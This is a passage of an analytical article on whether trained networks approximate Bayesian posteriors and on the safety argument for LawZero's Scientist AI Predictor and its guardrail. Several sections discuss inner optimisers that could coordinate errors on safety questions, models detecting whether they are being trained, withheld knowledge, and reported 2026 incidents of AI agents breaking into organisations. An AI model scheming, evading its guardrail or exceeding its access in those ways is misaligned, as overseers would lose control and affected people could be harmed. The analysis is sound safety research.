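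The second term reflects errors that can actually occur. Suppose a task always produces the same binary sequence, and the mixture gives some beginning of that sequence a probability of one in a million. If the network's next 1,000 forecasts after that beginning are replaced with 50%, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and under the mixture this happens only one time in a million, so η rises by no more than 0.001. On this task, however, the network's forecasts are uninformative for 1,000 steps in a row, which adds 500 to its total squared error. Li and Teng prove that for Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many tasks allow errors of this order.

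The result is much better on average. If tasks occur in use as often as in training, the gap adds an error of only order η. If no task becomes more than C times as common as in training, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add artificial examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. Their construction shows that a low average loss doesn't rule out errors concentrated in rare tasks, though it doesn't show that ordinary training concentrates them there.

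### Which prior does a network learn?

Language models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. One early explanation was that the model performs implicit Bayesian inference over the tasks it was trained on.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each sequence contained up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew the tasks from a fixed pool, whose size they varied.

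They compared the network with two exact Bayesian estimators. One had a prior over only the tasks in the pool, which made it optimal for the training data. The other, ridge regression, had a normal prior over all possible lists of coefficients, which made it optimal for new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the network closely matched the first estimator and did badly on new tasks. As the pool grew, the network moved towards ridge regression, and the change became sharp at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more training on the same pool generally brought the network closer to the first estimator. More training above the threshold brought it closer to ridge regression, even though it saw each task thousands of times and could have lowered its loss by specialising in the pool's tasks. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because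 the network departed from the best predictor for its training distribution.

In the inspector's problem, a network that learned her three fault rates as its prior would forecast a 38.5% chance of another fault after seeing faulty, sound, faulty. A network that learned a uniform prior over all rates would forecast 60%. If the true rate is 40%, only the second network will converge to it, because a learner can't converge to a rate that its hypotheses leave out.

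Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, revised this account. They studied regression, classification and a problem of drawing balls from urns, and described the network as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over the training tasks, and the generalising predictor has a prior over the wider distribution from which those tasks came. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

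γN^(1−α) × (advantage in training loss) − (penalty for extra complexity).

They estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, then raised the estimate to a fitted power β. With only α, β and γ fitted for each setting, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under training conditions not used for fitting. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average.

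On this account, a network generalises early because the generalising predictor is simpler, and memorises later because memorising fits the training data better. The time before it switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In the urn problem, even networks with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, contrary to Raventós and colleagues' claim that such networks only move towards the generalising predictor. Wider networks had a weaker complexity penalty and memorised more.

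Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, especially the prior. There is real evidence for their account because its three parameters predict new training runs, which a prior chosen afterwards to fit any behaviour would not do. The conclusion is still awkward for a safety argument, because convergence theorems hold the prior fixed, while here the effective prior changes with training length and network size. Training for longer may produce a learner that handles unfamiliar tasks worse. The formula also covers only two predictors and sequences like those in training.

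### Closer comparisons with exact answers

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested a wider range of patterns. One set of sequences came from random sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these sources, and the largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, while LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, did better. Exact Bayesian inference would stay correct on longer sequences, so the transformer had learned a method that works only over the lengths it had seen.

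They also trained networks on the outputs of random programs, each running for at most 1,000 steps. No exact benchmark exists for these data, so they used a loose upper limit on the loss, based on the length of each generating program. Every network's loss was below this limit. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low loss is compatible with Solomonoff's weighting of programs but is not evidence for it, because any good predictor exploits visible regularities.

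Later studies are designed to rule out simpler explanations for why a network's predictions match Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses problems with a known posterior and too many cases to memorise, so a network cannot match the posterior by recalling its training data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares the losses of a transformer and the exact posterior predictive after every token. Because two predictors can have the same average loss for different reasons, it also alters the source in controlled ways and checks whether the transformer responds as the exact predictive does.

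Evidence is mixed on how closely trained networks match Bayesian inference on unfamiliar data. *Learning Source Structure* cites work from 2024 in which transformers stayed close to Bayesian predictors on the families of functions they had trained on, but not on others. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often stayed close to computationally intensive sampling methods even when the test data differed from the training data. A network can therefore approximate a posterior very well on problems that its training covered, but there is no general rule yet for predicting how far the match extends beyond those problems.

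### The martingale test on language models

Researchers can check whether a language model's forecasts are consistent with any posterior, even though nobody can write down the exact posterior for a model trained on much of the internet. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and forecasts heads with probability 30%. It then generates 25 more flips and forecasts again. The generated flips contain no new information, so if the model's forecasts are consistent with a posterior, the second forecast must average 30% over many repetitions. This is the martingale property that Doob's proof uses.

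*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all now old. When the models continued a sequence of 50 coin flips by 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they continued it by 100, departures from that range became more frequent. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. On short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from Bayesian behaviour.

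Some failure over long sequences is unsurprising. If each generated flip has a 1% chance of throwing the model off course, the chance of this happening at least once is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make the same general point, and so base their main conclusions on short sequences. But accumulated errors matter for any system that conditions on a long record of its own outputs.

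Transformers also have a structural reason to depart from exact Bayesian inference: they read each observation together with its position, while an exact posterior for independent data does not depend on the order of the observations. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the tests rule out exact equivalence, but argues that a model's total log loss can still stay close to that of a Bayesian predictor. Li and Teng show that such closeness on average can coexist with large errors in rare cases.

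In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independently generated answers beforehand removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to be consistent with itself also reduced the drift, without lowering the model's accuracy.

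Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The property also does not imply that the forecasts are correct. An inspector who was certain of a false fault rate would still satisfy it, because her forecast would never change.

A related test applies to reasoning instead of repeated answers. A Bayesian's initial belief should not predict which way further reasoning will move it. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by regressing the change in a model's stated probability on its starting value. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can yet settle.

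### Does training sample from a posterior?

A separate question is when training amounts to drawing a network's weights from a posterior. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) observes that with a constant step size, the weights keep moving around an optimum, and that with suitable settings their distribution approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the method would closely resemble a known sampling procedure if the random variation in the gradients were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Developers do not normally train networks under either paper's conditions.

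*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard and colleagues, tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds functions about as often as Bayesian inference would. They trained standard networks many times until each fitted its training data perfectly, and recorded how often training produced each function. They then estimated the probability of each function under the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from drawing weights at random from the prior and keeping only those that fit the data. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks' bias toward simple functions comes mainly from how weights map to functions, and that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian method "to first order".

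This is good evidence about probable functions, but a guardrail may depend on improbable ones. If a hypothesis has a posterior weight of one in a billion, a million training runs will almost certainly not produce it, so such experiments cannot show whether training gives it the right weight. They also do not rule out second-order differences between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. In the debate on inner alignment, Hubinger attributed most of the danger to these differences.

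Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, each run would give only one draw. After her first three tests, the inspector's posterior predictive is 38.5%, but a single draw from her posterior would be 10%, 30% or 50%. A developer who trains one network has only one draw and cannot see how much others would differ from it. A deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several trained networks, comes closer to the posterior predictive but takes several times as much compute.

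It is also unclear what prior the weights correspond to. Bushnaq asks whether switching between learning over network weights and learning over short programs would add only a fixed amount of error. He thinks this probably doesn't hold for every type of network. It may hold for those that can simulate a general computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but his attempt to prove this ran into difficulties.

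### Exact Bayesian networks on shifted inputs

If trained networks predict worse than exact Bayesian inference would, using more computation to approximate it closely should help. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this by using hundreds of specialised processors to sample the posterior over the weights of modern networks far more accurately than anyone would in practice. On test data like the training data, averaging predictions over these samples beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles. But on images corrupted by noise or blur, the Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly, sometimes worse than a single network trained in the usual way.

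A second paper from the same year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explains how this can happen. Suppose one of a network's inputs comes from a sensor that reads zero throughout training. The weight on that input doesn't affect any training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior, say a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. After deployment the sensor reads 5. In each sampled network, the input then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 to the internal score, which can outweigh everything the network has learned. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused weight to zero, so the new reading changes nothing.

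Given its prior, the exact posterior correctly represents uncertainty about an input whose effect does not appear in the training data, though nobody chose that prior for what it implies about broken sensors. If the reading really did signal danger, the ordinary network would fail to respond to it. The paper proposes priors that keep weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary, which helps when those directions are irrelevant.

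The finding complicates Bengio's hope that more computing power would make a system safer. If the prior over weights is chosen for convenience, a closer approximation to the posterior can give worse predictions when conditions have changed. This result may not carry over to priors over explicit theories, but it shows that computing the posterior more accurately cannot make up for a poorly chosen prior.

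### Bounds that need no true hypothesis

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the question of whether a network is Bayesian. They are high-probability bounds on the error of any randomised predictor, and need neither realizability nor an exact posterior ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer fixes a distribution P over networks before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution Q by any method whatever. With n independent examples and errors scored between 0 and 1, a standard version states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

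expected error on new data ≤ training error + √( (KL divergence of P from Q + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

The KL term measures how far the data have moved the predictor from its starting point. P is often called a prior, but it need not describe anyone's beliefs or give the true hypothesis any weight. The bound still holds if P is chosen poorly, but it will be loose.

Suppose a network is trained on a million examples, its KL term is 20,000, and δ is 1%. The square root is then about 0.10, so a training error of 2% guarantees a true error of at most about 12%. For a single network stored as a compressed file, the KL term is roughly the file's length in bits times ln 2, so a term of 20,000 corresponds to a file of less than four kilobytes. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each would have a term of about 1.1 billion and a square root of about 23, which makes the bound vacuous because no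 error rate can exceed 1.

For years, nearly all generalization bounds for neural networks were vacuous. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed useful bounds for small networks that sorted images of digits into two groups. The bounds guaranteed error rates of at most around 16% to 22%, while the measured rate was about 3%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They trained only a small set of adjustable numbers so that the trained model would compress well, and mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution to keep the log loss finite. Their bound was about 12 bits per token, which is far above the true loss but below the 15.6 bits from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

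That calculation treats whole documents as the independent examples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead uses martingale methods to count individual tokens, which gives far more data points and useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose size and training data increase together in the most efficient ratio. As these models grow, the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant, but the loss varies less from token to token and compression reduces their accuracy less. The upper bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss therefore shrinks.

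These token-level bounds apply to the expected loss if the next token were redrawn after each context in the training text, averaged over those contexts. They do not cover contexts that never occurred in training. The document-level bound does cover new documents, provided they come from the same source as the training documents. A user's instructions or an attacker's prompt may come from a different source.

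Even a much tighter bound on average loss would not bound the risk of catastrophe. A system proven to err on at most one in a million inputs could still err every time in a situation that makes up one millionth of its inputs. At a billion inputs a day, that would be 1,000 errors a day. Log loss also does not measure how harmful an error is, so a wrong synonym can count as much as a wrong dose of medicine. A developer could define the loss as actual harm and apply the same theorem, but would then need many independent, correctly labelled examples from the conditions of use. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate of harm is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million harmless examples in a row, even for a fixed system with no KL term.

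### Calibration and reinforcement learning

A simpler test is whether a deployed model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that on multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before the final stages of training and 7.4 points afterwards. Falck and colleagues likewise suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on some of their martingale tests.

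Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) link such losses to the way developers score answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, which rewards confident guessing. Kim and colleagues report that a model's probabilities are better calibrated once its repeated answers have stabilised, so a model may have better information about its uncertainty than its first answer shows.

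Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes which outputs are optimal. Suppose the evidence in a question gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B a probability of 40%. A model that minimises log loss outputs these probabilities. A model rewarded with one point for a correct answer does best by always choosing A, so training pushes its probability for A towards 100% although the evidence has not changed.

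The usual penalty for departing from the pretrained model weakens this effect. If p is the pretrained probability of an answer, r its expected reward and β the strength of the penalty, the answer's optimal new probability is proportional to p × e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to about 11, a probability of about 92%. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood, but a reward is not the probability of any observation, so the theorems about posteriors give no reason to expect the result to approach the truth. The model's outputs also determine which data it learns from, as with any agent.

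Changing the reward can partly restore calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns the most on average by stating 60% confidence. Models trained this way were much better calibrated than those trained on correctness alone, and about as accurate.

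Calibration is still a property of averages. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 proposed actions a 1% chance of causing harm, and ten of them do. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow all ten. An exact posterior based on the same evidence might have assigned most of the risk to those ten, and a calibration test would not reveal the difference.

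## The safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor

The Scientist AI is a plan to train a network towards an explicit posterior instead of relying on ordinary training to approximate one. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, published a safety argument for the plan in the mid-2026 preprint *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

Bengio and colleagues worry that two parts of current AI training could each produce goals that nobody specified. A system that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards its answers for their effect on people. They instead propose a network called the Predictor, which only estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. It should be able to forecast what a scheming agent would do without scheming itself.

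### Facts, claims and explanations

Before training, a step called contextualization marks every record as either a fact or a claim. Facts are direct measurements, proven statements and program outputs. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a particular source said on a particular date. For example, if the Flat Earth Society asserts that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the Society asserted this, so the record is true even though the assertion is false.

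The Predictor then has to explain why people say what they say. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record, and must always include the claim itself among them. If a hundred papers report that a drug lowers blood pressure, the simplest explanation may be that it does. The Predictor therefore learns to assign a probability to "the drug lowers blood pressure" even if no record states it as fact. A user who asks about the drug in the factual form should get that probability rather than a forecast of what a doctor would say.

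The paper sets requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it. It also assumes that explanations based on facts about the world will dominate the posterior, because one fact can explain many separate claims. This assumption is plausible for blood pressure, where measurements constrain what people report, but less certain where almost everyone repeats the same untested belief, because "this is true" and "people believe this" then predict nearly the same records.

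### Training without a stake in the outcome

The training target is Pₙ, the exact posterior given a fixed dataset of n records. Training minimises a loss that is zero only if the Predictor matches Pₙ on every query. No part of training may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers after deployment. Bengio and colleagues call this condition consequence invariance. For example, if a published forecast moves a market, the developers may add that movement to a larger dataset for a later training run, but they may not select the version of the Predictor that had the best effect on the market.

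A symmetry is a relabelling of future events that changes neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future flips of a fair coin. Formally, a predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every symmetry. The exact posterior has this property.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the property rules out with a marker that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. Each published forecast influences the next step. A predictor steering the marker to +5 would push it right from every point below 5. But mirror symmetry requires a predictor that pushes right at −3 to push left at +3, so it cannot steer the marker to +5.

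It could still home in on 0, because that strategy is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this limit but does not analyse how many useful symmetries exist in the real world. Keeping and losing human control are unlikely to be mirror images under any realistic prior, so symmetry alone would not stop a predictor from steering towards one of them. A partly trained network also makes uneven errors, so it will almost certainly lack the property. The requirement therefore applies to the training process rather than to the network.

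### The guardrail

The Predictor does not act. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. The designers first specify a harmful event H. For each answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more.

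Raising a probability from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70, and raising it from one in a million to two in a million increases them by about 0.69. The rule therefore reacts almost as strongly when a tiny risk doubles as when a larger one does. It also treats withholding as the safe option, so a setting where withholding can do harm, such as emergency medicine, would need a separate analysis.

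Publishing a forecast can make it true. If publishing a 90% chance of a bank run would frighten customers into withdrawing their money, while publishing a 5% chance would reassure them, either forecast could be accurate. The scaffold has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Otherwise the Predictor's choice would influence the world in a way that nobody had approved.

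### What is assumed and what is proven

Bengio and colleagues use "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their formal definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for statements that rest partly on informal reasoning. The main parts of the argument have the following status.

| Status | Statement |
|---|---|
| Assumed | The Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use |
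| Assumed | It interprets statements as people intend them |
| Assumed | With the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps the added risk acceptable over a whole deployment |
| Proven from the first assumption | Confident answers that the posterior does not support become rare |
| Derived from all three, partly informally | The deployed system becomes safe in the limit of training |
| Proven if training favours dangerous predictors by at most a factor C_bad | The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell |
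| Argued but not established | C_bad and R_shell are both small |

The proven result about confident answers concerns what the paper calls epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 2%, for example, the Predictor fails if it puts the chance of harm below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. Every such failure requires an error of more than one percentage point. The result follows almost directly from the first assumption, which makes the share of errors this large go to zero, and therefore the share of failures too.

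The third assumption is necessary because small risks can accumulate. Suppose H has a probability of one in a million if the system stays silent, and each of 1,000 released answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01. A guardrail with α = 0.02 would allow every answer. If the increases add up, they total 10 and bring the probability of H to about 2%. The paper suggests dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the answers, but designers would first have to show how the individual risks combine.

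The argument for safety in the limit is that, if all three assumptions hold, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guardrail's decisions approach those of the ideal guardrail, which is safe by assumption. The paper puts this argument in an appendix as a fallback for readers who reject its main theorem. The argument is not fully proven because it relies on an informal claim that the Predictor is accurate. The step from answers to decisions also has gaps. Convergence across queries permits errors on rare ones, and safety could depend on a single rare query. If the ideal risk estimate is exactly at the threshold, even a tiny error can reverse the decision.

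### A bound for every stage of training

Because real training stops before the limit, the main theorem concerns the probability that the predictor is dangerous at any given training step. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Before training, the random choice of initial weights already makes some predictors more likely than others, and within each band a certain share of them is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these shares. Training then changes which predictors are likely, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger it can make the dangerous share within any band. At every training step,

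probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

After training, the dangerous share of predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of those shares, so it has the same bound. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band before training, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a billion.

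The bands are needed because a predictor's rarity among random networks is weak evidence that training won't find it. Accurate predictors are also extraordinarily rare, and training is designed to find them. Comparing predictors with the same loss separates the effect of training for accuracy from any tendency to favor dangerous predictors. But the theorem cannot show that training has no such tendency. If training always produced a dangerous predictor, C_bad would have to be at least a trillion in this example, and the bound would be useless. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the limit on C_bad is granted.

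The bound also applies to each step separately, so a developer who saved 1,000 versions during training and might deploy any of them would need to multiply it by up to 1,000. The theorem does not formally require the ideal guardrail to be adequate, but if it is inadequate, R_shell is unlikely to be small, because predictors that nearly match the posterior would be dangerous.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

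The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Causing such harm would probably require influencing each user gradually over a long period, with the guardrail wrongly approving message after message.

Suppose there are 100 critical messages for each of 100 users, and 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be

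0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever causes that pattern.

Independence between errors is a poor assumption here, because all the answers come from one set of weights. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 fails to recognise growing emotional dependence as a warning sign. That single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and if it did, the share of dangerous predictors would be about one in 1,000 instead of 10^(−20,000). Such a predictor needs no intention to harm to count as dangerous, because the definition depends on the effect of its errors. The theorem therefore covers this case, but the argument from coordination gives no reason to think it rare.

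Such a flaw may not be visible in the loss either. The paper requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. Suppose these questions carry 10% of the weight, spread evenly over a billion queries. The 10,000 critical queries then carry a millionth of the total weight. If the Predictor estimates a 0.5% risk for each of them when the posterior probability is 50%, each error adds about 2 units of log loss on that query, but together they raise the weighted average loss by only 0.000002.

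An appendix gives a more careful version of the rarity argument, based on the geometry of high dimensions. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way they can vary. The predictor is dangerous if too much of that direction's squared length lies in the dimensions that matter for H. Suppose 10,000 of a million dimensions matter and the predictor becomes dangerous at 2%. A random direction has about 1% of its squared length in those dimensions, and the bound on the share of directions that are dangerous is about 10^(−850).

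With 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 matter, the same formula gives only 14%. The result therefore depends on how many independent ways a network's errors can vary. Bengio and colleagues expect this number to be close to the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large, but accept that it may be smaller. A network with a billion weights has at most a billion independent directions in which small weight changes can alter its answers, and most of the variation may lie in far fewer. According to the appendix, the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie along directions that many networks share.

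### Could training favour dangerous predictors?

The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence invariance. The Predictor's training signal does not depend on which errors would bring about H, so training does not directly select for those errors. Training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only through features that do affect it, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. The appendix measures how much information these features carry about danger among predictors with the same loss, and suggests testing whether they can be used to identify members of a proxy for the dangerous group.

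This removes one important cause of misaligned goals, but the lack of a signal for danger does not bound C_bad. Training favors some predictors over others of equal loss for many reasons unrelated to anyone's intentions. If networks that learn quickly also tend to have the same blind spot about harm, training will increase the proportion of networks with that blind spot.

An inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues aims of its own, is a harder case. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors must form a rare pattern that training does not reward, whether they come from an inner optimiser or from poor approximation. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes long-running plans more difficult.

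But an inner optimiser would make coordination easy. One compact procedure that recognises safety questions and lowers the answers would produce thousands of matching errors without any communication between the answers. The risk depends on how often such a procedure arises in networks and whether the planning ability it needs also helps the network predict. If it does, training for accuracy could also produce the procedure. The paper includes this possibility in C_bad without estimating its size.

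The paper proposes testing the claim that R_shell is small by searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so simple sampling can't be used to check the most important bands. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that might help.

### Safe according to the posterior

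The theorem measures danger by the posterior and not by the truth, so it does not cover hazards that Pₙ itself fails to recognise.

The chemical plant example shows how this could happen. The plan to switch off the sensor and vent a tank had an estimated risk of only 0.9%, because the posterior gave 1% weight to the reading of "harm" as a gas leak rather than a log entry. A guardrail with a fixed threshold of 1% therefore allowed the plan. The Scientist AI's guardrail measures the increase in risk instead. If the normal probability of a leak is 0.01%, the plan raises the log-odds by about 4.5, so a guardrail with α = 1 blocks it.

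However, after a broken sensor misses a real leak and the weight on the first reading falls to 0.001%, the plan's estimated risk is 0.0009%. This is lower than the normal risk, so the guardrail allows the plan. A perfect copy of the posterior would make the same mistake and would count as safe under the theorem.

Contextualization would distinguish the statement "gas leaked" from "the log shows a leak", but the Predictor must still learn from its data what the first one means, so the argument needs the assumption about interpretation. Bengio and colleagues support this assumption by noting that a statement's meaning has to fit its paraphrases, translations, contradictions and related measurements all at once. They propose testing the assumption with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

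The safety argument also covers a posterior that explains its data through a hidden malicious agent. According to the argument, the Explainer's output should reveal such an explanation, and a posterior that models the agent correctly will predict the harm it causes, making the guardrail more cautious. This works if the posterior can foresee the agent's harmful effects, but it does not answer the malign-prior argument, in which the hypothesis itself makes false predictions at the critical moment. If such a hypothesis dominated Pₙ, the posterior would underestimate the risk. The proposed guardrail also lacks a protection here that the earlier harm bounds provide, because it uses the average over hypotheses instead of the highest estimate among the leading ones.

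Their reply to the objection about finite data has a similar limit. They say that when the data leave a danger uncertain, the posterior will reflect that uncertainty and the guardrail should withhold more answers. This helps if some hypothesis with noticeable weight describes the danger. The argument also does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, manipulated training data, adversarial queries or interactions between several Predictors.

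### What the Predictor knows but does not tell

A network might contain information that its answers don't reveal. The design reduces this problem by making the Predictor reason through statements in ordinary language. When the Explainer generates a chain of reasons for an answer, the Predictor assigns a probability to each step, and those probabilities determine the result. A false reason that sounds convincing should therefore conflict with other answers and raise the loss.

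In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio claims that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This matches epistemic caution, which tolerates uncertain answers and makes unsupported confident ones rare. For a guardrail, though, withheld knowledge can matter as much as a lie, because if part of the network represents an action as dangerous and the answer does not reflect this, the guardrail may allow the action. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal knowledge may have no expression in language, and rely instead on the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare.

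### Agents built on the Predictor

Most independent criticism has addressed the version of the Scientist AI that Bengio and others proposed in 2025. One commenter under *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* on the forum LessWrong argues that there is little difference between predicting and acting. For example, a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player, without any internal change, if people treat its outputs as moves.

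The 2026 design largely accepts this and allows agents, but places their goals in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. The safety theorem covers only the estimator. If the generator is a powerful agent, it may search for plans whose danger the Predictor underestimates, which would change the mix of queries the Predictor must answer accurately.

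*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, objects that asking the system how to cure cancer, for example, might produce a list of steps that includes building an agent. A guardrail could block that answer, provided the designers' definition of H covers what the agent might do. The post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what by observation alone, so a Scientist AI that never acts would fall behind systems that experiment.

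That objection is too strong as a claim of impossibility. The dataset would include the results of experiments that people have run, and the scaffold could request more. A reply under the post adds that causes generally come before their effects, a constraint that the 2026 paper builds into its causal models. But the paper acknowledges that some causal models remain indistinguishable, and it is an empirical question whether this kind of learning can keep pace with active exploration.

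Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the Predictor as one layer of protection alongside limits on access, independent checks and monitoring. They review incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into real organisations. In one set of cases, the agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left their machines online. A predictor that recorded this assurance as somebody's claim might have assigned some probability to its being false, but it would not have corrected the configuration error.

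### Tests of the argument

The preprint reports no experiments on a trained Predictor and leaves tests of contextualization, epistemic caution and R_shell to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the preprint, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also says that under clearly stated conditions the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small". That claim is stronger than the theorem, which gives no numerical value for either factor.

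In related experiments, LawZero researchers found that language models can recognise certain kinds of random noise in their own internal activity. Developers use one kind of noise during training and sometimes another when a model is in use, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect from the noise alone that it is being trained. This possibility matters for any argument that good behaviour in training will carry over to deployment, but the experiments did not test the Predictor.

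In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest system as still under development. Canada has promised the project 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.
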